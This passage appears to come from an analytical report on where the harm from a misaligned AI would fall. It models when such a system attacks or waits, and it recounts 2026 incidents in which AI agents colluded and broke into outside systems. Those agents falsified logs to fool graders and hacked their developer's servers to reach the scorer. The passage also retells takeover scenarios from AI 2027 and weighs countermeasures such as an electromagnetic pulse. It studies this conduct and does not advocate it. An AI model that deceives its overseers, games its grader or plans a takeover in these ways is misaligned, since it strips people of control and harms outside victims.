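Better detection alone makes an attack certain but lowers its chance of success from 0.48 to 0.30. The world is safer from a takeover, but A now faces an immediate attack that will probably fail but may still kill people. Because the system has had no time to spread, most of the damage could be in A. If the company also limits access, both an attack and its success become less likely than they were originally.

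Secrecy also matters, because the system hurries only if it knows that detection has improved. If it doesn't know, it keeps waiting, and the company has a 0.6 chance of catching it before it acts. A company that announces a new monitoring program a month before starting it gives a misaligned system a reason to act within that month.

A believable offer could also prevent an attack. Suppose the company promises the system enough resources to achieve half of what it wants. If the system is certain the company will keep its promise, the offer is worth 0.5 to it, slightly more than the 0.48 from waiting. If it thinks the chance is only 0.6, the offer is worth 0.3, and the system prefers to wait for a chance to attack.

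### A system that needs the country it runs in

An attack can also destroy things the attacker needs. If a system running in A disables A's electrical grid, its own machines will stop when their generators run out of fuel. If it kills the technicians, nobody will replace broken parts. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans own the computers AI systems need, and that humans and AI systems could both benefit if humans maintained the machines while the AI systems did other work. Until a system can replace the people, power plants and chip factories it relies on, it has a reason to keep them working.

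A misaligned AI that depends on certain services in the hosting state is less likely to cause widespread destruction there, but the state still isn't safe. The AI could protect the power company and threaten anyone who tried to disconnect the system, much as an occupying army may keep a country's mines open while it imprisons the government. Much of the population may have nothing to do with the services the AI needs, so its dependence on them may not protect those people.

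This dependence does not necessarily protect the country that built the system. If nine-tenths of the system's machines are in B, it relies mainly on B's electricity and technicians. It could do much more damage in A, where the company's engineers are trying to stop it, before disrupting its own operation. It might also need to spare a country that has neither built nor hosted it but makes its replacement chips.

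Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could use this dependence to deter an attack. In an emergency, an automatic mechanism could cripple the world's production of the most advanced AI chips. This might harm the AI a great deal and people much less, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware. But the mechanism would deter an AI only if the AI needed new chips and believed it could not disable the mechanism first.

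The country is protected only while the AI depends on its people. Robots that can repair data centers, for example, would make technicians less necessary. A system that expects to have such robots in five years has a reason to leave the country working until then. If it expects the company to discover its aims within a month, it can't wait that long. It might then try to coerce people into keeping it running, since it would stop running if it killed them.

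### Gaining power lawfully

A system could also gain power without attacking anyone. Companies gain it by selling things people want, and Salib and Goldstein compare AI systems to companies because both can pursue goals that differ from those of the people they deal with. Under current law, an AI cannot own property or enforce a contract, but a capable one could still gain resources by making promises or persuading people to act for it.

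For example, the AI might persuade a manager in A to set up a trading company and follow its advice. The company could pay taxes and use its profits to rent more computing power in B. People in A might lose business to the company, but so might people everywhere else it trades. They would see a successful company and might never suspect that an AI was choosing its goals.

Critics who expect AI systems to seek power peacefully are right that theft and violence are often unnecessary. But obeying the law would not currently protect a misaligned system from shutdown, because its developer may delete it even if it has never hurt anyone. The system would have to hide its goals or persuade the company to tolerate them, and it could lose everything if it failed. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant to give such a system a safer lawful option.

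The same rights could make a later attack worse. A system might trade peacefully until it was strong enough to fight without much risk. Salib and Goldstein think this would happen only if the system started out strong enough to threaten humans but too weak to be sure of winning, used its rights to become more powerful, and eventually gained so much power that it had nothing to fear from people and no use for trade with them. They would therefore forbid AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight.

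Such rules would work only where someone enforced them. A system could do business through a company in a state with weak financial regulation, and it might buy the support of that state's politicians first. If it ever used force, it might do so from there.

### Whether dictatorships are easier to capture

Harari argues that a dictatorship is easier for an AI to take over than a democracy. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI that had learned to manipulate the US president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and others. In a dictatorship, the AI would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". His book *Nexus* describes dictators as probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", according to SuperSummary's study guide of the same name.

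Harari supports this with Roman history. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, he says that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An AI adviser would be another powerful subordinate. The comparison is weaker for emperors whose generals overthrew them, since generals had soldiers. An AI adviser without an army would have to rely on the ruler's trust, and a paranoid ruler might switch it off because of a rumor.

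Checks and balances make it harder to seize power, but they can also make it harder to shut down an AI. Suppose a government needs a new law to order a shutdown, and the law needs the support of two legislative chambers and a president. If the AI has a 0.3 chance of winning over each, independently of the others, its chance of winning over all three is about 0.03, so it would be unlikely to get a law of its own passed. But it needs only one of them to block the shutdown law, and its chance of winning over at least one is about 0.66. A dictator who was not under the AI's influence could order the shutdown immediately.

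Democratic checks may also fail together. If legislators, judges and journalists all rely on the same AI system for information, one deception could mislead them all. Harari himself says that elections are not enough when a government controls the courts and the media, and he fears that bots could make public debate impossible. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, a review of *Nexus*, also reports his concern that voters cannot hold leaders to account for decisions made by computers they do not understand.

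Harari's example of Myanmar shows that an algorithm can influence a population without capturing its government. He says Facebook's algorithm, whose goal was to keep people on the site longer, learned to do so by spreading outrage. Facebook estimated internally that 53 percent of the videos people watched in Myanmar had played automatically. In Harari's account, the hatred this spread contributed to the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. The algorithm was not resisting shutdown. The victims were in a country that had only used the product, and the company that could have changed the algorithm was in the United States.

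Harari's argument is therefore stronger for a system that aims to control a government than for one that aims only to prevent its own shutdown. By the same argument, if A is a democracy and a dictator elsewhere has enough computing power to run the system, the system has a reason to seek power there, because it may be easier to gain control of the dictator's army and police than of A's. The dictator's people could then be the first to live under a misaligned AI, while A still had a working government and a chance to prepare.

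## Whom AI agents harmed in the incidents of 2026

No one has yet watched a capable misaligned system choose between its own developer and a more distant threat. But in 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations' computers, posted on websites without permission and worked around restrictions in tests, none of which their developers had asked them to do. These incidents partly test the premises that a misaligned system deals with the nearest threat first and that dealing with a threat means harming it.

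In late September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered the July attack on Hugging Face the most severe of his company's incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent six days at the company studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

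The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had already taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it to launch further attacks. Modal's technology chief told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

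Several other incidents happened while outsiders were testing a developer's models. Among these testers were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test security. The main cases of the year were:

| When | Developer | Who was affected, and where | Developer's oversight evaded? | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic (US) | Unnamed parties, country unknown | Missed until August | Break-in |
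| April–July | Anthropic (US) | Three unnamed organizations, country unknown | Missed until late July | Break-ins |
| From May | OpenAI (US) | A German programming wiki | Yes | More than 15,000 edits |
| June | OpenAI (US) | Australia's Medicare portal | Unclear; public in September | Break-in |
| Summer | OpenAI (US) | US Department of Education and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Unclear; agents exceeded their instructions | No non-public data taken |
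| July 9–13 | OpenAI (US) | Hugging Face (US), a Modal customer and other account holders | Yes | Private data and passwords taken |
| July 13–19 | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI itself (US) | Yes, until an alert on July 19 | Control of a research cluster |
| Reported in August | OpenAI (US) | Owner of a real website, country unknown | Irregular ran the test | Break-in |
| Reported in August | OpenAI and Anthropic (US) | Outside systems reached from AISI's tests | AISI ran the tests | 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs |
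| August | Moonshot (China) | A British or American test environment | An outside tester ran the test | Restrictions bypassed |
| October | Google (US) | Epoch AI, a research organization (US) | An outside company ran the test | Attempted break-ins |

Irregular also ran tests in which models from Meta and Google acted without authorization.

### Victims at home and abroad

AI agents broke into three organizations whose country is known. Two of them, OpenAI and Hugging Face, are in the United States, where the agents were developed, and the third was the Australian government. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary, places the events in the United States, but the Hugging Face break-in was not purely American, because the agents took passwords and keys from its servers in four regions.

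The Australian breach happened in June, but the public learned of it only in late September. Australia had not built the model. *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, argues that the breach was the first to raise the prospect of an AI system committing a hostile act that no government had chosen.

If we include websites that agents altered or used without breaking in, the count is three inside the United States and three outside it. The additions are Vanderbilt University inside the country, and the German wiki and the University of Toronto outside it. The wiki's administrator had the most obvious nuisance. Agents that were supposed only to read the web left one another messages there, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that they kept posting after the administrator began deleting their pages. Reuters'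 *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) says that similar activity on more than ten other sites did not amount to hacking.

Counting the Department of Education and the SEC would put the United States ahead, five to three, but neither agency seems to have lost anything. At the Department of Education, the agents found keys to government data but gathered only public information. At the SEC, they took public information and posted it elsewhere, which nobody had told them to do. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

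Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that most of the agents' activity involving the government was routine research, and that models often use government websites because they treat them as reliable. This explanation does not involve the government's power to order a shutdown.

The countries of most of the victims are unknown. Anthropic declined to name the three organizations its models had breached. In its first report on the Hugging Face attack (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI said its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, but it did not say who owned those accounts. OpenAI also found at least 53 cases in which an agent had uploaded a ChatGPT user's image to an outside website, and those users could live anywhere.

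The number of affected websites is also unknown. Sydney Von Arx, a spokeswoman for one research group, told Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." The group said it had credible signs of agents on 23 sites nobody had reported before.

Even if most victims in a complete count were American, the result would be hard to interpret. Many of the world's large online services are American, so agents that chose sites only for their usefulness would still affect many Americans. To separate this effect from any tendency to harm the builder's country, we would need many incidents involving developers outside the United States.

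Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the only such case in the table. NDTV carried a news agency report that the Chinese model had bypassed a test environment belonging to AISI. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American organization, and does not mention AISI. In both accounts the model got around restrictions set by foreigners, and neither account describes any harm in China. A single case that may have harmed nobody is weak evidence of where a Chinese system would do damage.

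### Evading the developer without damaging it

In most of these cases, the developer missed what its agents were doing and other people suffered the damage. Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its agents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review more than 140,000 test runs, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. The organizations had not noticed the break-ins either, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's review missed a fourth, the January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company found only in August, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

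"Evaded" may be too strong a word for these cases. Irregular had given Anthropic's models internet access through a misunderstanding, and the agents had no need to hide if nobody was watching them. Anthropic's failure to notice shows that it controlled the agents poorly during those weeks, but not that they treated it as a threat.

OpenAI's agents did more to avoid detection. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the records examined contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automated program they thought would grade their work. But people would later read the same records to find out what had happened, so the falsifications could have deceived the developer as well.

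Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An internal team saw some of the behavior in late May, but the people who responded to a related fault in early July did not understand its significance.

OpenAI is also the only developer in the table whose own agents clearly damaged it, and the order of events is relevant to the premise about the nearest threat. In May, agents began filling the German wiki with messages. On July 4, heavy use by agents brought down one of OpenAI's internal services. Between July 9 and 13, agents broke into the Modal customer's application and then Hugging Face. From July 13 to 19, they turned back to OpenAI's networks and gained full control of a cluster of research computers.

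If acting against the developer includes getting around its restrictions, the agents acted against OpenAI first, because they had to get around its restrictions before they could reach anyone else. But the first people they bothered outside the company were in Germany, and the most serious intrusion at OpenAI came after the one at Hugging Face. Many agents were working on different tasks, so the sequence does not reveal a single plan. However, an attacker that always dealt with the nearest threat first would probably have disabled OpenAI's controls over it before spending days on a company that could not switch it off.

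Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that even inside OpenAI, the agents were aiming at the automated systems that scored their work, and that OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart people. The agents were not trying to stop people from shutting them down, and they did not change the records that the scoring systems reviewed. OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

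### What the agents wanted from their victims

The test at the center of the Hugging Face attack, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of them, and some were impossible because the test's designers had made mistakes. Ninety-three percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the grader would also check how they got each answer and reject any shortcut. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers. In fact, OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack would have gained them nothing.

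The agents attacked Hugging Face even though it could not have switched them off and was not in conflict with them. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* calls the company a shortcut, meaning that the agents attacked it because it might hold something useful. The premise about the nearest threat does not cover such a victim, because an organization can be harmed for what it stores, wherever it is and whatever power it has over the system.

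The later intrusion at OpenAI fits the five premises less well than it fits the Center for AI Policy's example of a system that hacks its owner's servers to control its reward. OpenAI's agents broke into their developer's computers to reach the grader. This gives some support to the conclusion that the builder is in danger, but the danger comes from keeping the grader on the builder's own machines. If a developer hired a foreign company to grade its models, the agents could break into that company's computers for the same reason.

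The incidents give less support to the premise that an AI deals with an obstacle by harming it. The agents mostly used false records, borrowed accounts and workarounds to get past obstacles. These methods could do a lot of damage, but usually to someone other than the party in the agents' way. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

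Some agents also hesitated. One paused, writing in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, but another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it realized the company was real, according to dpa (2026). Any premise about what a misaligned system would do has to allow for such differences between agents, even those doing similar work.

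These accounts contain no evidence that survival was the main motive. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had done the most to drive the attack. A system whose main goal was to keep running would have had good reason to avoid a conspicuous attack involving 700 agents, although it might have misjudged the risk.

However, a system can resist shutdown without valuing survival, as Omohundro's chess robot would. An agent willing to attack an unrelated company over a test score might also act against an engineer who tried to stop the test early. In OpenAI's case, the agents did their damage before any such conflict arose. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last such warning.

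### Tests that put outsiders in reach

Who was harmed also depended on how people set up the tests. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's account of incidents in tests run by others, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access to make conditions closer to a real attacker's. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of these test conditions, AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do something similar.

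In one of Irregular's tests, the victim was the owner of a real website whose name happened to match the made-up name of the target. The model broke into the site, believing it was part of the exercise, according to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic likewise described its own incidents as closer to a failure of testing than of alignment. On that view, some of these agents did roughly what they were asked to do, but on the wrong systems.

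The October case was even more artificial. Trajectory Labs, an AI security company, asked agents to find the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI. It told them never to stop or give up. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that about 40 agents sent 36,411 requests to Epoch AI's website in three hours. Some posed as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs said the agents were using Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not verified this, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on November 2.

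The agents went to Epoch AI because it runs FrontierMath, and to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material about ExploitGym. If Trajectory Labs had asked for the answers to a French school exam, the agents might have gone to a ministry in Paris. Some of the incidents did not begin as hacking tests. The agents that used the German wiki were looking up information, and those that visited the Census Bureau and the SEC were in training.

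The damage was also small compared with the harm predicted in the argument. According to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack would reach far beyond the developer's country. Its agents might also be able to disable their controllers, which would give them choices that the agents of 2026 did not have.

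### Incidents nobody has to report

The United States dominates the table partly because American companies have disclosed so much. According to Fortune (2026), US law does not require OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though the EU's AI Act may. Fortune also reported that independent researchers, not OpenAI, identified several of the affected websites. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that efforts inside OpenAI to widen one investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. Willison notes that OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged the investigation.

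Much less is known about China. A Bloomberg columnist reports in The Korea Times that a Huawei executive wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were describing. She thinks similar incidents will probably happen in China eventually, and complains that neither country can see much of what the other is building. A lack of known victims in China could mean that Chinese agents cause less harm, or that Chinese companies say less about it.

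The best independent evidence also has gaps. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand records of what agents did and thought, but the records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They mainly studied July 7 to 13, so they did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing beyond what they had noted. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves and interview staff.

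Other events of the year that people have linked to dangerous AI do not belong in the count. In November, Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reported that someone had used a Chinese model, DeepSeek Flash, to attack a European telecommunications provider and 13 affiliated firms. The agent gained access to millions of patient records. This was misuse, because a person had removed the agent's safeguards and chosen its goals, and the researcher who discovered it said that it had done exactly what that person wanted.

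Investigations of that month's outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration pointed to ordinary faults, including a router installation and a software bug. The US homeland security secretary relayed a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was to blame. The outages would have greatly increased the American total if AI had caused them.

### The cost to developers and their country

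The developers' largest known setbacks came from their own response to the incidents. After the July attack, OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs and accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls. On September 25, shortly after disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on government websites, it paused the training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. The Wall Street Journal reported a few days later that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

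Anthropic faced similar consequences, although none of its known incidents damaged its own systems. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another AI-generated summary, says that the breaches led to a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organizational changes at the company.

Members of Congress also began questioning OpenAI. In a letter of September 2, Representative Casar's office (2026) called the company's earlier answers insufficient and complained that it had not released its logs. In a letter of September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of taking steps that would make future investigations harder, and argued for mandatory independent audits. Such inquiries take up executives' and engineers' time and could lead to stricter laws.

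These losses fell mostly on American companies, which gives some support to the idea that the builder's country suffers from its own misaligned systems. But people, rather than the agents, imposed them. The agents did not stop Anthropic's training, and OpenAI could legally have continued its own. A developer that faced less scrutiny, or cared less about safety, might have patched the flaw, told nobody and lost almost nothing.

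The outside victims had no such choice. The German wiki's administrator was deleting pages months before OpenAI paused anything.

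## How much of the harm would fall on the developing state

The last premise is that the harm falls mainly on the developing state. The incidents of 2026 cannot show whether this is true, because they did little damage and most of the victims' countries are unknown. A system able to overcome its controllers could do far more harm, much of which might occur long after it first acted and far from the people who built it.

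### A shrinking share of a growing total

The developing state's share of the world's total harm so far can fall while its own losses grow. In the earlier example, A's share dropped from 90 percent after a week to 6 percent after a year, because only about 5 percent of the later damage fell on A.

If everyone dies, each country's share of the deaths equals its share of the world's population, which is about 4 percent for the United States and 17 percent for China. These shares are the same regardless of which country built the system or where the deaths began. A government that expects extinction has good reason to fear it, but not to think its own people would suffer more than anyone else.

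Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that even a determined attack would not easily kill everyone. If many people survive, the developing state's share of the deaths depends on its population and on how much more dangerous it is to live there than elsewhere.

Suppose half the people in the developing state die, and a tenth of the people everywhere else. If that state is the United States, American deaths equal 2 percent of the world's population and deaths in all other countries equal 9.6 percent. Americans then make up about 17 percent of the dead (2 out of 11.6), although an American was five times as likely to die as a foreigner. The table compares this with China and with a country that has 1 percent of the world's people.

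| Developing state's share of world population | Its share of deaths if its people are five times as likely to die | How many times as likely they must be to die for it to suffer half the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 99 |
| 4 percent (United States) | 17 percent | 24 |
| 17 percent (China) | 51 percent | 5 |

For most countries, the harm could fall mainly on the builder only if the rest of the world largely escaped. But a small share of the total harm does not mean that the builder's people are safe. Building the system could make Americans five times as likely to die as Canadians, even if 83 percent of the dead were foreigners. Americans would probably care more about their added risk than about that percentage.

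The developing state's share of the harm also depends on how harm is measured. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output, so if damage were spread evenly across the world economy, the country would bear about a quarter of the financial losses, far more than its share of the world's population.

### Damage short of a catastrophe

A misaligned system might also do a lot of expensive damage without killing many people. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) considers futures between extinction and great abundance, in which AI accidents become routine. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, because nobody can foresee all the ways small failures will interact. An AI accident might cost from millions to billions of dollars. A country could absorb one,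 but enough of them could use up much of what it gained from AI.

Jackson argues that countries that move early on AI may suffer heavy losses and fall behind countries that adopt it later and manage the risks better. Suppose country A gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 60 to accidents, while country C starts later, gains 80 and loses 30. C's net gain is then 50 units a year, compared with A's 40.

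Jackson argues that early movers suffer because they use AI widely. This gives some support to the premise that a misaligned AI would harm the country that built it first, since a country that builds powerful AI will often be among the first to use it. But a country that imports AI can also use it widely. Jackson also counts misuse and unrest over lost jobs, which could hurt a country even if its AI systems all did what their developers intended.

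Some accidents would spread beyond the country where they started, which would reduce that country's share of the harm. Jackson compares them to a campfire left untended in a dry forest, and expects damage to travel through shared infrastructure, supply chains and information systems. He also mentions systems that disrupt infrastructure to secure more power for themselves. If that power is electricity, the system would need it where its machines are, so the harm would begin in the country that hosts them.

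### Who is hurt first in takeover scenarios

Several writers have described in detail how a misaligned AI might take over. Their stories reflect what they expect or find plausible, and are not evidence that events would go that way. One of the best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. They compare guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than any human to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

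By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has a misaligned model, Agent-4, whose goals are to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data center, because the company will let it design its successor as long as it appears obedient. It secretly sabotages research that might expose it. The company's safety team finds suspicious signs but no proof, and a committee of managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

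In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, whose real purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December, Agent-5 is advising senior American officials. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. The American and Chinese systems then strike a deal and present it to humans as a peace agreement. Both countries hand over control to a joint successor, which inherits the distorted values of both systems.

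In mid-2030, the joint system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone without symptoms, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

OpenBrain is therefore the first party that Agent-4 deceives, and the US government is the second. But nearly three years pass between the first deception and the attack, and for much of that time people are better off than before, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. The attack hits other countries on the same day as the United States, and Americans make up about 4 percent of the dead.

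A system that intends to kill everyone has a reason not to start by attacking only the country that built it. Such an attack would warn other countries, which may still have armies, laboratories and the means to shut it down. The more thoroughly the system plans, the less likely it is to start this way.

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain finds enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down before it has physically hurt anyone. The company returns to older models and trains a new one, Safer-1, that reasons in plain English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts, so it cannot plot for long without being caught. This caution sets the United States back. Agent-4 could speed up AI research seventyfold, but Safer-1 speeds it up only twentyfold, so OpenBrain loses its lead. To win it back, the president effectively shuts down the advanced projects of five other American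 companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain.

The danger then moves to China, where DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too but cannot slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government settles for a quick fix that seems to work, but the AI later betrays the ruling party. In both endings, a misaligned system deceives its own developers first.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A new system starts out on its developer's machines and deals with its developer's staff every day, so almost any story about a deceptive AI will have it deceive them first. Writers have much more freedom in deciding where the physical harm starts, and Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to have it start everywhere.

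In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo said he expected events to lead by default to an AI takeover and human extinction, because AI systems could pursue their goals better without people. He put the odds of a much better future at roughly 25 to 30 percent. He did not recommend the slowdown ending either, calling it a "terrifying path".

He also thought it quite plausible that China would steal an American company's model weights. In the story, DeepCent has already stolen and deployed an earlier OpenBrain model. That model is mostly harmless, but a state could just as easily steal a misaligned one before anyone noticed the problem. It would then be running a dangerous system it had not built and did not fully understand, and some of the harm could fall on that state instead of the developing state.

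Countries that neither build nor run the system may suffer from the race to build it, even if no AI attacks them. In *AI 2027*, some Chinese officials urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of the American companies' AI chips. In the slowdown ending, China considers going to war if it cannot get the United States to slow down too. If China invaded Taiwan, the first people to die because of the race might be Taiwanese.

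*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes some of the earlier assumptions by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors that are only a month behind. If several misaligned systems built in the same country fought over its data centers, much of the damage could stay in that country. Such a conflict is a more plausible way for harm to be concentrated there than an attack by a single system that has no rival and can wait until it is ready to attack everyone.

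RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that does not involve human extinction. In an exercise run four times, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The agents control robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. The attack is global, so it does not single out the country that built the agents. But that country could also face retaliation if other governments believed it had launched the attack on purpose.

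### A captured government and an unharmed population

A misaligned AI can harm a country's people through death, injury and poverty. It can also cost the government its authority, meaning its power to make decisions and have people carry them out. These harms can happen years apart. The argument that a misaligned AI would harm the country that built it is much stronger for the government's authority than for people's lives.

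In the race ending of *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future. No one has died by then, so the concentration of deaths cannot yet be calculated. But the loss of authority has fallen almost entirely on the United States.

Agent-5 achieves this by working through the existing institutions. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still manage to shut it down. Instead, it gives officials excellent advice, trades favors between them and keeps evidence against it from reaching the oversight committee. It mostly follows the rules, though it might blackmail a stubborn official if it were very sure it wouldn't be caught. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist.

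The American government loses control first in this story largely because it has the best access to Agent-5. OpenBrain restricts the system at first, and the people allowed to talk to it include leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, many of whom use it for hours every day. Foreign allies are angry to learn that they have seen only obsolete models, but this also means that the newest system has had fewer chances to influence them. A developing state that keeps its most powerful AI to itself to gain an advantage over other countries also becomes the first to depend on it.

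Agent-5 seeks influence in Washington partly because officials could stop it, but also because they control money, weapons and permits that it wants. An AI might therefore want to capture a government even if that government had little power to order a shutdown.

How bad a loss of authority is depends on who is judging. The slowdown story includes a democratic revolution in China, which would be a total loss for the ruling party, though many ordinary people might regard it as a gain if it spared them. A leader deciding whether to build a powerful AI may therefore have personal reasons to fear misalignment, even if the country's population would be harmed no more than any other.

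A government can also lose its authority to people who control an obedient AI. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the outcomes of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the slowdown ending, a few company leaders and officials imagine secretly making the AI systems loyal to themselves. To prevent this, the committee that oversees OpenBrain lets all its members read the records of every conversation with the models. A successful plot would harm the developing state's institutions first, but the cause would be human ambition, and the AI would be doing what some of its developers wanted.

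### The cost of shutting it down

People may do a lot of damage while trying to stop a misaligned system. This damage counts toward the total harm because it would not happen without the system, but it falls in different places from the damage the system does itself.

The simplest response to a misaligned AI is to cut power to the data centers that run it. If most of the machines are in country B, B loses the use of some of its most expensive equipment, and the data centers' other customers lose their services. If the operators cannot isolate the machines and have to black out a whole region, homes and hospitals there also lose electricity. The company in country A that built the AI loses its product, but unless A also hosts the machines, people there may hardly notice the shutdown. The hospital in country C that relied on the AI has to do without it.

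These local measures may be too late if the system has already spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures with worldwide reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and the release of specialized AI programs. Vermeer assumes the rogue system has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He leaves out cutting the power to data centers because it is too local for such an emergency.

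The United States would create the electromagnetic pulse by detonating nuclear warheads high above the ground. The pulse would cause sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, it would induce 500 volts across an antenna one centimeter long, which could permanently damage small electronic components connected to it. But buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more exposed, so the pulse might cut off electricity to the people trying to fight the AI while leaving many of its processors intact.

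One detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need 50 to 100 detonations to cover its own mainland and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. A weaker pulse would reach much further and could cover more than a million square kilometers. A circle of that area has a radius of more than 550 kilometers, so a warhead aimed at a data center in a small country would also affect neighboring countries.

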